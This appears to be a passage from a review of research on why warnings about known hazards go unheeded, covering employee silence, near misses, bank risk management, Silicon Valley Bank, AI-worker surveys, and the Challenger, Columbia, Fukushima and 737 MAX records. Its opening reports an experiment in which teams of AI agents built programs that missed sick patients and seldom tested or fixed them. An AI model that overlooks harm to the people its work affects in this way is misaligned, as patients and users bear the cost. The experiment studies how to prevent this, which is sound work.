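The researchers gave the task to a single agent or to a team of nine, all running on the same Anthropic model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

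The transcripts suggest that diffusion of responsibility was a major cause. The term comes from research on bystanders, who may fail to help in an emergency because each expects someone else to. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

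Having agents review each other's code did not reliably work, even in versions where the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models but not others, and making every programmer personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. Naming one of the eight agents as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average score by 26 points. The gain was 32 points when the project manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole team. The lead alone worked unevenly on two of the models, while the combination was more reliable.

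The researchers assigned the safety lead as part of the experiment, so the improvement is good evidence that the role made a difference. Their explanation of why it did is less certain, because they used another AI model to label the transcripts and told it beforehand how each program had performed. The model had to support each label with a quotation, but a reader who knows that a program missed half of its patients may still find more lapses in the transcript, as human investigators do when they know the outcome.

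A second task also gave weaker support. Agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Differences in testing and repair consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A company could not have predicted a team's behaviour on one task from its behaviour on the other, or from tests of a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, so agents from other developers might behave differently.

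These agents could not lose a promotion or be hurt by a colleague's dislike. Narrow assignments seem to have been enough to make them overlook a danger that a single agent would have caught, which resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy. A human safety lead would have the same overview, but would also have their pay and their standing with a boss at stake.

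## Surveys and field studies of silence, reporting and risk staff

Researchers have also studied people in their own workplaces, using interviews, surveys and records of errors. The results are harder to interpret than those of an experiment, because a hospital ward or bank that differs from its peers in one way usually differs in others too, and people who agree to talk about keeping quiet may not be typical.

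### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell a boss something they thought was important. Only about half felt comfortable speaking up in general. Some of the others could raise a problem with a particular task, but not with how the organisation worked. A ferry engineer in that position, for example, might report a swollen battery cell without adding that the test programme is too short.

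People most often avoided discussing the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Another 35% had kept quiet about problems with the organisation's processes or performance, the category closest to a known hazard. One man said he and his colleagues generally told project directors nothing about holes in the research process.

When explaining their silence, 30% of the employees said they feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship they relied on, and 25% thought that speaking up would change nothing. Fear of punishment was less common, coming up in 22.5% of the interviews. Rules against retaliation can protect employees' jobs but can't stop colleagues from leaving them out of meetings.

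Most of the 34 also believed that their colleagues knew about the same problem and were keeping quiet. This matters to a director who assumes that somebody would have told him. If ten people know about a hazard and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, he has a 97% chance of hearing about it. But Milliken and colleagues found that employees learn to keep quiet partly by watching what happens to each other. If all ten saw the same colleague humiliated for speaking up, their decisions are not independent, and the director may hear nothing.

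The 34 out of 40 is the share of people who withheld at least one concern, not the share of concerns that go unreported. Suppose an employee has 20 concerns over several years and withholds each one with a probability of 10%. The chance that she withholds at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. So the result is compatible with a workplace where people report nine concerns out of ten. The sample was also small and consisted of part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study of speaking up.

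People may also keep quiet without having had a bad experience. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and later surveys to study beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They identified five:

- The boss will take criticism of a project personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
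- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms a career.

Employees in the study withheld even suggestions that would have helped the company. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the study's explanation that speaking up can seem risky "because it seems wrong or out of place". An employee who believes this may never find out whether her boss would have listened.

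The belief about solid data is especially harmful when hazards are rare. The ferry engineer has seen one swollen cell in forty and no fire, so she may wait for better evidence, and the next evidence could be a fire. Waiting for solid data is still sensible for most everyday complaints, which is probably why people do it.

Employees who feel powerless also tend to keep quiet, according to a laboratory experiment and two surveys described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. This is consistent with Milliken's interviews, in which a quarter of interviewees saw no point in speaking.

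### Why good wards recorded more errors

Silence also distorts the statistics that managers use to judge safety. In the best-known example, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied errors in giving drugs to patients in eight hospital units. Detected error rates were higher in units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, although she had expected units with better leadership and staff relationships to have fewer errors. The unit with the highest rate had more than ten times as many detected errors as the one with the lowest, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

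Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. She then asked a second researcher to interview and observe the staff, without telling him her results or hypothesis. In the two units with the most reported errors, he found nurses who described mistakes as natural and normal to document. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse in one of the stricter units said she was made to feel like a misbehaving two-year-old after making a mistake.

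The second researcher's observations are the best evidence for this explanation, because he did not know which units were supposed to be open. But Edmondson proposed it only after the data contradicted her original prediction, and the study covered only eight units. Some units may really have made more errors because they gave more drugs or treated sicker patients.

A ward with more errors can have fewer reports. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors in a month and its staff report 90% of them, while another makes 40 and its staff report 10%. The safer ward has 18 reports and the more dangerous one has 4. A hospital that rewarded low counts would reward the more dangerous ward and teach the safer one to report less.

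A low count can therefore mean either that staff make few errors or that they are afraid to report them. Checking for errors in another way can help show which. Suppose a pharmacist checks the more dangerous ward's charts and finds 10 errors, of which staff had reported only one. That suggests staff report about 10% of errors, so their 4 reports would correspond to roughly 40 errors. This estimate assumes that staff were as likely to report the errors the pharmacist found as any others. If obvious errors are easier for both staff and the pharmacist to spot, the true number is higher.

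The same check would work in other organisations. A ferry company could inspect a random sample of batteries and count how many of the faults its engineers had already logged. It should do this separately for each team, because Edmondson found large differences between units in the same hospital. A company-wide average would hide a team whose manager punishes bad news.

### Which near misses airlines learn from

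Even when people report an incident, the organisation may not learn from it. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data from 1990 to 2007 to test whether American airlines became safer after accidents and near misses. Its statistical method, a fixed-effects Poisson regression, suits counts of rare events and compares each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences between airlines, such as their usual routes, do not distort the result.

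Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the possible danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses with no clear warning of serious danger. Madsen explains in Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* that airlines learned from a near miss only if it fit a recognised category and people knew that events in that category had caused accidents before.

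These results agree with the laboratory finding that near misses make people more careful when they can see how close they came to harm, and extend it to companies with safety departments, regulators and a lot to lose.

Chance variation does not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of near miss. An airline could appear to learn because a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one, but this would probably make airlines seem to improve after both kinds. It is less clear whether the airlines or their regulators did the learning. If regulators order changes after incidents of a familiar type, an airline may improve because it has to, and unfamiliar incidents may prompt neither the regulator nor the airline to act.

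The researchers' example of an ignored warning is Southwest Airlines Flight 1455. In March 2000, its pilots approached a short runway at Burbank, California, too steeply and too fast. The aircraft crashed through a metal barrier at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had landed this way before without trouble, and those near misses had been taken for successes. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway.

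Counting near misses does not settle what they mean either. Georgetown University gives one month of figures from four airports whose equipment recorded whenever two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
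| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near collisions, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. The university's release gives Atlanta's rate as 31% higher than Minneapolis's, but these counts make it about 11% lower. None of the near collisions became a collision. The researchers ask whether a busy airport with many near collisions is more dangerous or just more skilful at keeping aircraft close together, and the counts are compatible with either.

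Airlines can use a century of crashes to recognise dangerous kinds of incident, but developers of a new technology lack a comparable record. When an AI agent does something no system has done before, the incident fits no existing category and has not been linked to any accident, so it resembles the near misses from which airlines failed to learn.

### What made NASA notice its near misses

The airline study leaves open whether leaders can make an organisation better at recognising near misses. Dillon, Madsen and colleagues examined this using records of problems on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. BYU News reports that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, instead of passing them off as successes, when its leaders emphasised the importance of the project or emphasised safety over other goals such as efficiency.

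The second result is slightly surprising, because important projects usually come with more pressure to finish. Perhaps people look harder for faults in projects they think matter. If so, emphasising a project's importance should help most when staff can report a fault without threatening the launch date, though the study doesn't settle this.

These records have the same weakness as the hospital's error counts, because more recorded near misses could mean that staff noticed more of them or that more of them happened. NASA's leaders may also talk more about safety just after something has gone wrong, when engineers would be looking for faults anyway. The study supports the view that leaders' priorities affect what gets recorded, but it is weaker evidence that a speech about safety would have the same effect. Madsen says leaders have to back up their words, because employees are good at working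 out what managers really value.

Columbia was lost during a period when NASA recorded few near misses, although foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches.

### Whether powerful risk managers make banks safer

Many organisations employ staff mainly to notice and report hazards. These staff can be ignored as easily as anyone else, so researchers have tried to measure their standing. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, did so for more than 70 of the largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks.

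Ellul and Yerramilli built a risk management index from facts in the banks' public filings. Several concern the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk across the company: whether the bank had one, whether that person was among its five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Others concern the board's risk committee, such as how often it met and whether any of its independent members had banking experience. The index combines these facts using principal component analysis, which weights them to capture as much of their shared variation as possible.

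Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", measured by a bank's average share return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen days).

Powerful risk officers may have stopped their banks from making dangerous loans, or cautious banks may have both avoided such loans and paid their risk officers well. Suppose 30 cautious banks each lose 5% in a crisis and 30 bold banks each lose 15%. If 24 of the cautious banks and 6 of the bold ones have strong risk departments, banks with strong departments lose 7% on average and the rest lose 13%. Strong departments seem to reduce losses by 6 percentage points, even though they have no effect in this example.

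Causation could also run from risk to risk management. A bank planning to enter a risky business might hire a strong risk officer in preparation, which would make strong risk departments look less effective than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by using each bank's index from an earlier year and by comparing banks with themselves over time from 1995 to 2010. This rules out constant differences in caution between banks, but not changes in a bank's caution. If a new chief executive sells the riskiest loans and promotes the risk officer in the same year, for instance, the promotion could appear to have made the bank safer. The study is therefore decent evidence that banks with strong risk management tend to be safer, but weaker evidence that promoting a risk officer would make a reckless bank safe.

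The index also measures formal standing, which can differ from influence. In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed the risk managers of two large British banks, given the pseudonyms Saxon and Anglo, for five years. Their earlier article on the same banks, *How Experts Gain Influence* (2013), reported that the two risk departments had the same influence in theory. In practice, Saxon's took part in important work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialism.

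The researchers attribute much of the difference to toolmaking, their term for how risk managers adopt and rework tools such as reports and models. A risk manager who relies on personal contact can influence only the executives she knows, but a report that executives understand and use in their own meetings can carry her warnings to people she never talks to. Success also depended on working with other departments and putting specialist findings into language they could use.

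Two banks are too few to tell how much of the difference between them comes from the tools rather than from personalities or the chief executives. An influential risk manager also does not necessarily make a bank safer, because the manager may have gained influence by telling executives what they wanted to hear, as an auditor who becomes a trusted partner might. If a warning depends on a tool, someone who dislikes the warning can also alter the tool.

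### How Silicon Valley Bank changed its model

This happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve published its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* the following month. The bank had taken large deposits from technology companies, which could withdraw them at any time, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise.

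The bank measured this danger with a standard model that estimates how much a change in rates would reduce the value of everything the bank owns minus everything it owes. From 2017, the results repeatedly exceeded the bank's own limits. In April 2022, the bank responded to a breach by assuming in the model that depositors would leave their money for longer. This lowered the calculated risk without changing the bank's bonds or depositors.

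A simplified example shows how much one assumption can matter. Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of bonds and owes depositors $90 billion, so its owners' share is $10 billion. The bonds lose about 6% of their value for each percentage point rise in interest rates. If rates rise by two points, the bonds lose about $12 billion, more than the owners' share.

Cheap deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, because it would have to pay more to borrow the money elsewhere. If the bank assumes that depositors stay for two years on average, this benefit is worth about 2% of deposits for each percentage point, or $3.6 billion, and the bank loses $8.4 billion, or 84% of the owners' share. If it assumes five years, the benefit rises to $9 billion and the loss falls to $3 billion, or 30%. The bank could therefore quickly move from far above a 40% limit to well below it by changing this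 assumption.

Models need correcting as evidence comes in, so changing an assumption can be reasonable. The Federal Reserve's reviewers considered this change poorly supported, although the bank had a study of its deposits. Much of the money had arrived too recently to show how long it would stay, and rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner. Anyone reviewing such a change can ask whether the managers would have accepted equally weak evidence for an assumption that made the risk look worse.

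The bank also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates, because it was more worried that falling rates would reduce its profits. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk. The bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, while rates were rising, so it would have scored poorly on Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

In March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. Kroll and colleagues date the change of assumptions to about two and a half years before the failure, while the Federal Reserve's review describes a change in April 2022, less than a year before the failure. The bank may have revised its models more than once.

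The breached limits are unusually good evidence of a known hazard, because the bank set the limits and recorded the breaches before anyone knew the outcome. The review is less reliable on how much blame each party deserves, since the Federal Reserve was investigating its own supervision. Federal Reserve supervisors also had plenty of warnings on file, with 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks.

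### Interviews with people who build AI

No research on AI companies is yet as detailed as the Silicon Valley Bank review, and most of it relies on interviews. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who worked on making AI systems fair and accountable. Many said their organisations acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and did not reward the work in performance reviews.

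Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, found that AI ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their concerns were hard to express in the metrics that managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on, so a worker who had persuaded one product manager might have to start again with another. The researchers concluded that people who raised ethical problems took on great personal risk.

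Both studies predate the current generation of AI agents, but a more recent one describes similar conditions. In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), lead researcher Alessia Vlasceanu describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily name problems with their systems, such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and safeguards they wanted to add. Many lacked the authority or time to add them, and said that deadlines and rewards favoured speed over rigour. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* likewise lists a lack of power to act among four common barriers in the earlier literature.

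If these engineers are right, better training in spotting hazards would help little, because warnings fail after the hazard has been spotted. But these interviews mostly record the engineer's side. A manager might reply that the engineer's safeguard was expensive, or that it guarded against a minor problem. A researcher would also need the evidence behind the concern and the manager's reasons for rejecting it to show that a company discounted a hazard.

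The number of people employed to raise such concerns may also be changing. Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* tracked jobs in what she calls the responsible-technology workforce. Roles focused on ethics, such as AI ethicists and algorithmic auditors, fell from 58% of these jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical roles concerned with compliance grew. The fall in share does not show how many ethics jobs disappeared. If the number of ethics jobs stayed at 58 while the total workforce grew from 100 to 725, their share would also fall from 58% to 8%.

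### Surveys of AI workers

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported on a study for the US government that described serious worries among workers at leading AI companies. Researchers use surveys to estimate how many people have such worries and keep quiet about them.

A survey by Movchan Agency found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% feared losing equity in their company. Milliken's interviewees had worried more about how they would be labelled and about their relationships. The difference may arise because a few companies employ many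 of the AI industry's specialists and unvested shares can be very valuable, but it may also reflect the choice of questions.

Like Milliken's 85%, the 82% is the share of workers who stayed silent at least once, not the share of concerns that went unspoken. If episodes of silence were scattered randomly among workers, an average of 1.7 each would leave 82% with at least one and 51% with more than one, which is close to what the survey found. The question also covers accuracy and capability, so it includes workers who doubted a sales claim as well as those who thought a model was dangerous.

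The result depends even more on who answers. Suppose that only half of AI workers have ever kept quiet in this way, but that they are four and a half times as likely as the others to answer a survey about it. The survey would then report 82%. A response rate would show how large this distortion could be. If 90% of the people invited had answered, the true figure would have to be close to 82%, whereas if 5% had answered, it could be almost anything. Without a response rate, the survey shows that some AI workers have kept quiet about these subjects, but not how common this is.

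Public statements are a poor substitute for a staff survey, because an employee takes much less risk by signing a letter alongside her boss than by telling him that his launch is unsafe. Fortune (2026) reported, for example, that the signatories of a July 2026 letter on preparing to slow AI development included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

Companies' policies are easier to collect, though they show what a company promises rather than what its staff do. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy on raising concerns, xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public, and the Chinese company Z.ai preferred not to answer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) included 16 questions for companies on whistleblowing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)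 gave OpenAI's framework 25% for speak-up culture, because the framework refers to the policy on raising concerns but does not itself guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. A company could raise that score by adding those guarantees to its framework, even if nobody believed them.

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, interviewed current and former employees of frontier companies and found that many did not know, understand or trust their internal reporting systems. One interviewee felt uncomfortable even asking about them. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, much like the employees in Milliken's study who feared becoming outcasts.

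AIWI also points out that three quarters of the people who received awards from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to resolve the problem internally. These people had spoken up, so in their cases the failure came after the report. But they are a small and unusual group, and the figure doesn't measure how many others never told anyone.

A survey designed for the frontier companies could fill part of this gap. AIWI and Coventry University have invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to say what concerns they have, what stops them from speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns. The survey doesn't record IP addresses, and respondents need not name their employer. To filter out impostors, it includes questions that only industry insiders should be able to answer.

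That anonymity should make people more honest, but it makes the results harder to interpret. When anyone with the link can respond, nobody knows how many employees saw the invitation and ignored it, and a cluster of answers could come from one unhappy team. A company could send the same questions to everyone on its staff list and publish the response rate for each department, but employees who distrust its reporting channels may well distrust its survey too.

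## Accident inquiries: what was known and what was decided

An official accident inquiry can summon witnesses and read their old memos, whereas an anonymous survey of AI workers depends on who chooses to answer. The inquiry can therefore trace a single warning from the engineer who gave it to the official who made the decision. By the time of the Challenger accident, engineers had been putting their warnings in writing for more than eight years.

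### The record on Challenger's seals

The shuttle's two booster rockets were made of stacked steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments, and the second was supposed to hold if hot gas got past the first. In 1977, Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, filled a case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, did. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, he wrote two memos objecting to the design, and his branch chief signed them in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure", but the commission found no reply to either memo.

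Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981. A year later, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part with no backup. But its managers kept citing the second ring as a reason to fly. In January 1985, hot gas got past the first ring in two joints during a launch with the seals at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Marshall reviewed the problem in an 18-page document and stated that low temperatures made such leaks more likely. Nine days later, NASA headquarters received a one-page chart that did not mention temperature and listed the second ring among the reasons to accept the risk.

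That April, gas burned past the first ring in another joint, in a booster's nozzle, and damaged the second ring. The erosion was more than twice the maximum a recent analysis had predicted. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, declared the problem a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the commission that a constraint required him to check before each flight whether new evidence had changed the case for flying. The officials above him did not know about the constraint.

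Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a similar failure in a joint between segments could cause "loss of human life". In October, his colleague Robert Ebeling wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the team working on the seals. In December, while that team was still looking for a solution, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, told the commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." An entry dated five days before the launch listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called a mistake.

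In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials at headquarters on every case of damage to the seals, and advised that it was safe to keep flying while engineers worked on a solution. The commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. At least some of these officials therefore had the evidence but accepted the advice that it was safe to fly.

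### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. That evening, Thiokol's engineers explained by teleconference that cold hardens the rubber and makes it slower to seal. Boisjoly compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the seals were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier launch, 53°F.

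Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes Marshall's reaction. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing the joint's first temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He said the shuttle might not fly until April with a limit of 53°F. Some evidence supported him. A ring had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F, although not in a real joint, and a flight at 75°F had also leaked gas, which suggested that cold was not the cause. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked.

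Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided without the engineers, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

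Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready to fly, but that on the night before the launch "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." This reversal matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose everyone had agreed that there was a 20% chance of losing the shuttle. Thiokol could not then have proved either that the launch was safe or that it was dangerous, so the shuttle would have stayed on the ground under the usual burden of proof and flown under the reversed one. Feynman pointed out at the hearing that the engineers could not have proved that the seals would fail, because even on the fatal flight one joint failed and five held.

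The warning went no further than Marshall. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass it on to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. At about 11:30 that night, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters and about ice on the launch pad, but they didn't mention the seals. Mulloy regarded the seals as a problem for his own level, and one that Thiokol had now resolved. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

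Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the earlier damage to the seals, and that the review records would show this. The commission searched several inches of paper from the reviews for Challenger's flight and found no mention of the problem. It concluded that senior officials would very probably have delayed the launch if they had known all the facts. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on what those officials said after seven people had died, when few would have admitted that they might have launched anyway.

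The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that the remarks from Marshall had made much difference to him. Lund said they had made him wonder what he had missed. His account is closer to Prendergast's model, in which employees move towards a superior's opinion, than to a deliberate gamble.

### What the full flight record showed

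The argument that night depended partly on whether cold had damaged the seals before. Managers looked at the seven flights with damage and compared their temperatures. Four had flown with seals at 63°F or below and three at 66°F or above, so temperature seemed to make little difference. After the accident, the commission plotted this comparison, then added the flights that had come back undamaged:

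| Temperature of the seals | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

The undamaged flights had all been warm. If temperature had no effect, the seven damaged flights would be scattered at random among the 24, and the chance that they included all four of the coldest would be

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033,

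or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose where to divide warm from cold after seeing the results. The record also could not show how likely a joint was to fail completely at 26°F, since no shuttle had flown with seals within 25 degrees of that.

Thiokol had other evidence that supported the same conclusion. In 1985, its engineers had squeezed a ring between two metal plates and moved the plates apart to imitate the opening joint. At 100°F, the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F, it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall that August.

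The managers considered only the flights with O-ring damage and ignored those without it. The commission found that nobody at NASA or Thiokol had analysed the full record, including the engineers who opposed the launch. Those engineers had a stronger case than they realised, and a simple table of all 24 flights would have given Boisjoly the number he was asked for.

### Columbia's foam

NASA's original requirements for the shuttle did not allow its fuel tank to shed debris that could endanger the vehicle, but foam insulation broke off from the start. After Columbia's first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Staff came to treat the damage as a "turnaround" issue, something to repair before the next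 flight. After a large piece came off in 1983, they closed the case because they had repaired the tiles, and recorded no correction to the foam.

In October 2002, a piece of foam about a foot long broke off and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers instead asked for a study of the cause. The study's deadline slipped until after Columbia's next mission, in January 2003, when foam hit the shuttle's left wing during launch.

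Columbia spent about two weeks in orbit with a hole in its wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing, and there were at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Managers did not pursue the requests. They believed that a foam strike could not seriously harm the shuttle, and that nothing could be done if it had, which made pictures seem pointless. The board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have saved the crew. It also criticised the safety staff for staying silent when they could have questioned both beliefs.

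### One tsunami and three nuclear plants

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the worst-hit reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled most of the backup power, and three reactors melted down.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. It based the calculation on a 2002 assessment by a government earthquake panel, which had warned that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's Pacific coast. Staff presented the result to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, in June 2008. The next month, he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further. In the meantime, TEPCO left the plant with defences designed for waves of about 6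 metres. It reported the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck the plant.

This warning reached Muto with its estimate unchanged, and he could have acted on it. He had a reason to want more research, since experts disagreed about the government panel's assessment. But a study helps manage a hazard only if the company decides what to do in the meantime and what result would make it act. TEPCO took no interim precautions, so in practice the study had the same effect as rejecting the estimate.

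A sea wall might not have been ready in time. TEPCO's staff thought it would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build, and the tsunami came less than three years after Muto's decision. Watertight doors and backup power on higher ground would have been quicker to install. Japanese courts have disagreed about whether executives should have ordered such measures. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but the Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment in 2025. That year, Japan's Supreme Court also upheld the acquittal of Muto and a colleague on criminal charges. By contrast, the commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made in 2012.

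The Onagawa plant, run by another company, Tohoku Electric, was closer to the earthquake and faced a wave of about 13 metres. The plant stood at 14.8 metres, and although the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, the main site stayed above the water. Former colleagues credit the height to Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president of the company who helped plan the plant in the 1960s. Others thought 12 metres would be enough, but Hirai insisted on more, citing a great tsunami in 869.

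Further south, the operator of the Tokai Daini plant had raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local government published a new tsunami assessment in 2007. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres. Workers had not finished sealing part of the wall, so water disabled one pump and, as a result, one of the three backup generators. The other two generators kept the cooling system running.

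Each explanation for the difference has some support. Outside pressure helped at Tokai Daini, where the new figure came from a public authority, so the operator couldn't easily keep it private. Onagawa had a respected engineer, Hirai, who would not give way. But cost may matter as much as either. Hirai argued for a higher site before construction began, when it mainly meant changing the plan for the earthworks. Tokai Daini needed 1.2 metres of extra wall, while TEPCO needed a huge barrier around a working plant, and announcing the reason might have led regulators or local residents to demand a shutdown. Three plants are too few to separate these explanations.

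Tokai Daini was also lucky, because a wave as high as the one at Fukushima would have gone far over its new wall. Its managers acted on a warning that called for a small and affordable change, so the plant's success doesn't show that they were more cautious than TEPCO's managers.

### The 737 MAX and the ten-second response

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS, a system that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down to help prevent a stall.

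In September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control system, activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator test. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The company recorded the test result in internal documents but did not report it to the FAA. Some Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to check the aircraft on its behalf knew about the result.

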